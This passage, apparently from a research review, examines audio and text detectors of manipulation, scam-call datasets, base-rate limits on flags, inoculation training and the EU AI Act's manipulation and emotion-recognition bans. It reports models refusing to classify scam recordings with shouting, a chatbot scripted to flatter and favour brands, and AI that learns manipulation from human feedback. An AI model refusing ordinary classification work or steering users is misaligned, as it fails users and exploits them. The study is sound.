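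In Pittiglio's own checks on part of the training data, adding sound improved detection of only one of the six fallacies, slogans, for which F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.71. Pittiglio attributes this to the distinctive pitch of slogans, which is plausible because politicians often deliver them as applause lines. Sound adds little for most of the other fallacies, such as an appeal to authority, which depends on the speaker's words and not the tone of voice.

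Sound has helped with the related task of picking out claims worth fact-checking. *Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates, Speeches, and Interviews Using Audio Data* (Ivanov, Koychev and colleagues, 2023) trained models for this task on 48 hours of American political speech. With several speakers, adding sound to the words improved the results considerably. This may be because a voice reveals who is speaking, and some politicians make more checkable claims than others. That can't be the whole explanation, because for a single speaker a model with only the sound could outperform one with only the text.

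### Scam calls

Fraudsters often rely on urgency and authority, so scam calls are a natural place to look for manipulation in the voice, but privacy makes real ones hard to share. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAntiFraud-28k*, transcribed real Chinese calls and had synthetic voices read the transcripts, then used language models to write many more, for a total of 28,511 calls. The researchers made the voices in fraudulent calls sound more urgent, authoritative or falsely friendly, so a detector that learns to find urgency in these calls may only be detecting the urgency they added.

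*SAFE-QAQ* (2026) makes the strongest case for analyzing the audio of scam calls, arguing that transcripts miss tone, stress and background noise. It describes an audio model trained by reinforcement learning to reason about a call before judging it. The model scored about 90 out of 100 for detecting fraud in one collection of calls, compared with 79 for DeepSeek-R1 reading transcripts. But the audio model had been trained on calls from the same collection and DeepSeek-R1 hadn't, so the training could explain the gap.

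*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) reprints scores that allow a closer comparison. On the same collection, Qwen2-Audio had an F1 of 0.71 with transcripts, 0.69 with recordings, and 0.85 with recordings when it also reasoned step by step. The reasoning seems to have mattered more than the sound, but there is no score for transcripts with the same kind of reasoning.

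Vo and colleagues also built a small detector that analyses the audio of a call and updates its estimate of the risk every two seconds. On 320 synthetic English calls it had an AUC of 0.995. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen scam a higher score than a randomly chosen honest call, so guessing would give 0.5. But call length alone gave an AUC of 0.86, which suggests the test was easy. The result is therefore weak evidence about tone of voice, especially as the detector could also have learned to recognise words from their sound.

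The Chinese calls could also be classified from their words alone. In *TeleAntiFraud 2.0*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier based on word counts had a macro-F1 of 0.995 on transcripts of the older collection, which left almost no room for audio to improve the result. They therefore generated pairs of calls that begin the same way and diverge later. In one call, the caller might ask for something sensitive outside official channels, while in the other, the person called can check the request officially. Trained text classifiers scored only 0.65 to 0.68 on these pairs.

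Many larger models labelled every call as fraud. This was right 66.7 per cent of the time, because two-thirds of the calls in the main test were fraudulent. Gemini Pro, tested on both recordings and transcripts, was right more often with recordings in the June set (65.4 against 59.7 per cent) and less often in the July set (58.2 against 61.6 per cent). All four figures are below the score for flagging every call.

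In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on real recordings of 50 scam calls and 50 ordinary ones from YouTube, and on transcripts of the same calls. The average F1 was 0.969 with recordings and 0.992 with automatic transcripts. Having a Turkish speaker correct the transcripts made almost no difference, so transcription errors did little harm.

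These scores leave little room for improvement, and uploaders may have chosen unusually obvious scams. Most of the gap arose because some models refused to process recordings of calls that involved swearing, extortion or people posing as police, and the researchers counted each refusal as a miss. The same models were less likely to refuse the transcripts. Eren and colleagues think shouting and aggressive voices set off the models' safety filters, which would mean that a menacing tone helped some scammers avoid detection.

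## Can a flag be trusted, and does it protect anyone?

Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which manipulation is common. Manipulation is probably much rarer in ordinary speech, so a smaller share of flags will be right there.

The audio model that judged film dialogues in the previous section had a recall of 0.348 and a specificity of 0.822. Suppose it screened 10,000 clips.

| | Half are manipulative | One in a hundred is manipulative |
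|---|---|---|
| Manipulative clips | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags (× 0.348) | 1,740 | 35 |
| Other clips | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Mistaken flags (× 0.178) | 890 | 1,762 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1,740/2,630 ≈ 66% | 35/1,797 ≈ 2% |

In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and s the specificity, then

precision = rb / (rb + (1 − s)(1 − b)).

If one clip in a hundred is manipulative, half of the model's flags will be right only if its specificity, s, is about 0.9965. This follows from its recall of 0.348, since 0.348 × 0.01 must equal (1 − s) × 0.99. The model could then wrongly flag only about one innocent clip in 285, but it now flags more than one in six. Better recall wouldn't help much, because a detector that caught every manipulative clip would still need a specificity of about 0.99.

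Dividing a detector's recall by the share of innocent items it flags is a quicker way to judge it. Here the ratio is 0.348/0.178 ≈ 2, so a flag roughly doubles the odds that a clip is manipulative, whatever they were before. The text detectors for film dialogue aren't much better. A flag multiplies the odds by about 2.6 for a model trained on marked lines and by about 1.5 for MentalMAC. If one dialogue in a hundred were manipulative, fewer than 3 per cent of either detector's flags would be right.

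The rate of one in a hundred is an assumption, since nobody knows how common manipulation is in everyday talk. Specificity might also be higher there, because the non-manipulative film dialogues came from a search for manipulative ones and are probably harder to classify correctly than most everyday conversation. But everyday manipulation may well be subtler than the kind in films, which would lower recall.

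### Who bears the errors

If the audio model judged 20 innocent clips of one person and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.822²⁰ ≈ 98 per cent, so nearly everyone would soon have one on record. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent. Someone with a stern voice might be flagged repeatedly while a soft-spoken colleague was never flagged, and three flags against the same person could all result from one feature of their voice.

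Detectors may also flag people who have good reason to be upset. A tenant who writes that her landlord is "poisoning my children with black mould" has used loaded language and an appeal to fear. The landlord's reply about "some minor condensation" may be more misleading, but detectors find strong wording more easily than understatement. Campaigners for urgent causes would have the same problem.

The clearest evidence about speakers of other dialects comes from software for related tasks. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) found that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition from five large companies and found average word error rates of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. A manipulation detector could pick up the first problem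 from its annotators and the second from its transcripts. Tone is also hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* repeat the Act's warning that the expression of emotion varies considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one person.

When a detector misses manipulation, the victim is the one harmed. Wang and colleagues consider manipulation more insidious than hate speech and more dependent on context, and they print a manipulative film dialogue that GPT-4 failed to recognise. If half of a couple's arguments involve manipulation and the audio model does not flag a particular argument, the chance that it was manipulative falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. A manipulative partner could still cite the result as proof of innocence. Worse, the detector might flag the victim if she is the one who finally shouts.

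### How much certainty does each use need?

Warnings to a reader can be useful even if many are false alarms, because the reader decides what to do next. Suppose checking a message takes 20p worth of someone's time, and a manipulative message costs them £15 on average if they don't check it. If one message in a hundred is manipulative, checking them all isn't worthwhile, because each check saves an average of only 15p. But if a flag is right about 2 per cent of the time, checking a flagged message saves about 30p, which is more than the check costs. This assumes that the check works and that people keep checking after dozens of false alarms, which they may not. The warning should also keep to what the software has found. If that is only a deadline, "Find out whether the price really goes up tonight" is better advice than "this seller is manipulating you".

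Errors matter more in moderation. If a voice-chat service screened 100,000 clips a day with the audio model and removed every flagged one, it would delete about 350 manipulative clips and 17,600 that weren't manipulative. It would also leave about 650 manipulative clips online. Human reviewers spending 30 seconds on each flagged clip would need 150 hours a day, and they would often lack the facts to judge it.

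Researchers who study large collections can correct for some of the errors. Epidemiologists do this for imperfect medical tests with the formula

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

If the audio model flagged 18 per cent of a collection, the estimate of the true share would be 0.002/0.170, or about 1.2 per cent. But the specificity of 0.822 comes from only 90 clips. If it were 0.83, the estimate would be 5.6 per cent, and if it were 0.81, the estimate would be below zero. Comparisons are safer, provided the detector's error rates stay the same throughout. For example, a researcher could ask whether appeals to fear became more common before an election.

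Evidence in court is the hardest use of a detector to justify. In an evenly balanced civil case, a flag from the audio model would move the probability from 50 to 66 per cent, enough to decide the case if the judge accepted it without question. But the model has no information about the parties beyond what the judge can hear on the recording. Its error rates also come from comparing its output with the opinions of students who had read film scripts. A lawyer could reasonably use a detector to search thousands of hours of sales calls for passages worth hearing, as long as the court then judged the passages themselves rather than relying on the flags.

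### Does it help to know the techniques?

People could learn to spot manipulation themselves instead of relying on software. Much of the research on this uses inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. The theory holds that people are better able to resist a misleading argument if they have first seen a weakened version of it, along with a warning and a rebuttal.

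Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five short videos about manipulation techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising the techniques and more confident in doing so. Viewers also got better at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content and at deciding what to share. A field study with 22,632 YouTube users also found a small improvement in recognition, of about 5 per cent.

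Games can have similar effects. In *Bad News*, players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) found that 15 minutes of play helped people resist false posts that had gone viral and used the game's techniques. The 2,188 participants in their two experiments were visitors to the game's website, who were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

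A training programme can seem to work merely by making people more suspicious. Suppose that before training, people call 60 per cent of manipulative posts and 30 per cent of honest ones manipulative. If the first figure rises to 75 per cent afterwards and the second stays at 30, they have become more discerning, but if the second also rises, to 45, they have only become more likely to call any post manipulative. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games with this distinction in mind, and concluded that the games mostly made players more inclined to call any news false.

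*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust. The meta-analysis is a better guide than a few studies of games, so suspicion is probably not the main effect of inoculation.

But recognising a technique and judging a claim are different skills. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but didn't help them tell true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. This could be because true posts are often emotional too. Someone who has learned to distrust appeals to fear might ignore a true warning, such as an engineer saying that a dam is about to fail.

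It is also uncertain whether people use the training when nobody is testing them. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced their engagement with it more than labels marking posts as false, although the benefit varied from post to post. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, accept that inoculation helps people name a technique when a researcher asks, but doubt that the skill carries over to scrolling through a feed full of emotional posts.

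Nearly all of this research concerns public misinformation, and a video about false dichotomies may do little to help someone whose partner uses guilt to manipulate them. Recognising persuasion also does not always protect people from it. A persuasive tone of voice worked on listeners who could tell that the speaker was trying to persuade them.

### Warnings during a conversation

A warning at the right moment doesn't depend on people remembering their training. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested such warnings with an animated dog that sits beside a chatbot and barks when a separate language model, Llama-3.3-70B, detects manipulation. The model checks each exchange for five "dark patterns", ways of steering users against their own interests. They include flattery, favouring a brand, and claiming human memories or feelings. The dog displays the suspected pattern with a question to make the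 user think again, without giving a verdict.

The 150 American participants planned a trip to Paris with a chatbot and then researched a work presentation. The chatbot was instructed to include a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies, each of which led to a choice. In one, it praised a hotel as "a boutique gem" and described another nearby in a plain sentence, although the first had lower ratings and cost more. Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

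| Help given (30 people per group) | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warnings reduced compliance significantly. They didn't increase flagging, and 80 per cent of all participants flagged no manipulative messages. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that noticing manipulation and resisting it may be separate. That could be right, but participants may also have seen no point in flagging a message that a warning had already identified.

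Requiring a written reply did not help, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The results don't show that it did harm, either, because the two groups with warnings did not differ significantly. The effect of the briefings was close to significant, and with only 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

The hotel choice is the best evidence that warnings protected anyone. Half of the people without help (15) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent (4) of those with dismissible warnings. Most of the other choices are harder to interpret. For example, after flattering participants, the chatbot made a suggestion they could accept or decline, and it may have been a good one. Compliance was measured only on choices that followed a dark pattern, so someone who had started to refuse everything would also have scored well.

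The test was also unusually easy for the dog, because 10 of the 28 replies contained a scripted manipulative pattern. In the group with dismissible warnings, it missed 1.27 of those 10 on average and barked at 4.07 of the other 18, so about 68 per cent of its barks matched the script. If one reply in a hundred were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, about 4 per cent of its barks would be correct, and it would bark at nearly a quarter of the chatbot's replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to repeated warnings, and that a faulty monitor can steer people away from accurate information.

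Labels may protect people even less. People often fail to notice advertising in a chatbot's answers. In a shopping study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe, "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. In another study, participants who realized that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

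Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since February 2025, when the European Commission published guidelines on it. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

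The ban covers only AI systems, so it doesn't apply to the human boiler seller. EU consumer law already prohibits misleading and aggressive selling, even without significant harm. If the company replaced the seller with an AI voice using the same January pitch, an authority would have to establish all of the following for the ban to apply, with a plausible causal link between them.

| Element | What the authority must establish | Possible evidence |
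|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Recordings, the system's instructions, and proof that the deadline was false |
| Distortion of behaviour | The aim or effect was to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, so that they decided differently | Sales with and without the deadline |
| Significant harm | The decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to | Customers' losses, debts and circumstances |

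A technique detector can help establish only part of the first element. It could mark the deadline in a transcript, but the Act does not treat every deadline as manipulative. The European Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, and deceptive techniques as those that present false or misleading information. To show either, an authority would need to know how the system worked or whether the deadline was real. A transcript would also be little help in detecting some of the subliminal techniques in the Commission's guidelines, such as playing sounds too quiet for people to notice or altering users' perception of time.

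Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be intended and whether it has to be hidden. Under the guidelines, it doesn't have to be intended, so the ban can cover software that learned to manipulate from training data or by exploiting human feedback. It doesn't have to be hidden either, if people are aware of the influence but can't resist it. An AI version of the father's open guilt trip could therefore count, although Susser and colleagues wouldn't call it manipulation. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions against harm.

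An authority can establish distortion by showing that the technique was likely to substantially affect an average member of the group it targeted. It doesn't have to prove that a particular customer changed their mind. If a system tailors its messages to individuals, the authority may instead consider the effect on a specific person. A count of techniques is weak evidence of an effect, since the frequency of manipulative cues didn't consistently predict changes of opinion in Google DeepMind's experiments. The boiler company's own sales tests would be much better evidence.

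The boiler case would probably fail on harm, because a £90 plan that is a reasonable buy doesn't seriously damage anyone's finances, even if the pitch was manipulative. The guidelines say authorities should consider how severe, lasting and widespread the harm is, and how vulnerable the people are. They distinguish a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, from one that is merely more engaging because it seems human. A manipulative goodbye that prolongs a conversation by a minute or so would not meet this standard, but hearing one every night could if it made the user dependent.

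The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that by early 2026, a year after the Act's bans took effect, nobody had announced any enforcement action over prohibited practices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, postponing many duties and adding bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gives 2 December as the start date for the new bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists harmful manipulation among the prohibited practices, along with emotion recognition in workplaces and education.

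### Inferring emotion from a voice

The ban on emotion recognition could affect manipulation detectors. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include the voice but not the content of written text. The guidelines also apply the ban to inferring intentions. Software may detect that someone has raised their voice, but inferring that the person is angry counts as emotion recognition.

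In the guidelines' call-centre example, an employer may not use voice recognition to track whether its staff are angry, though it may use the same software on customers. It may also use the software to train staff, if personnel managers don't see the results and the results don't affect anyone's job. By the guidelines' reasoning, it would probably be illegal for the boiler company to use a detector that judges from its sellers' tone whether they mean to frighten customers, even if the company wanted to stop them manipulating people.

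Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal, but since 2 August 2026 organisations using it have had to inform the people exposed to it, with exceptions for criminal investigations (Mondaq, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*). The stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition, will apply from 2 December 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The EU AI Act exempts purely personal use, so someone who used a detector on a partner at home would have no duties under it, but the company that made the detector would.

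The boiler company could probably avoid the ban on emotion recognition by analysing only transcripts of its sellers' calls, although data protection and employment law would still apply. The detector would then catch a false deadline if it had the real price list, but it would miss a frightening tone of voice.
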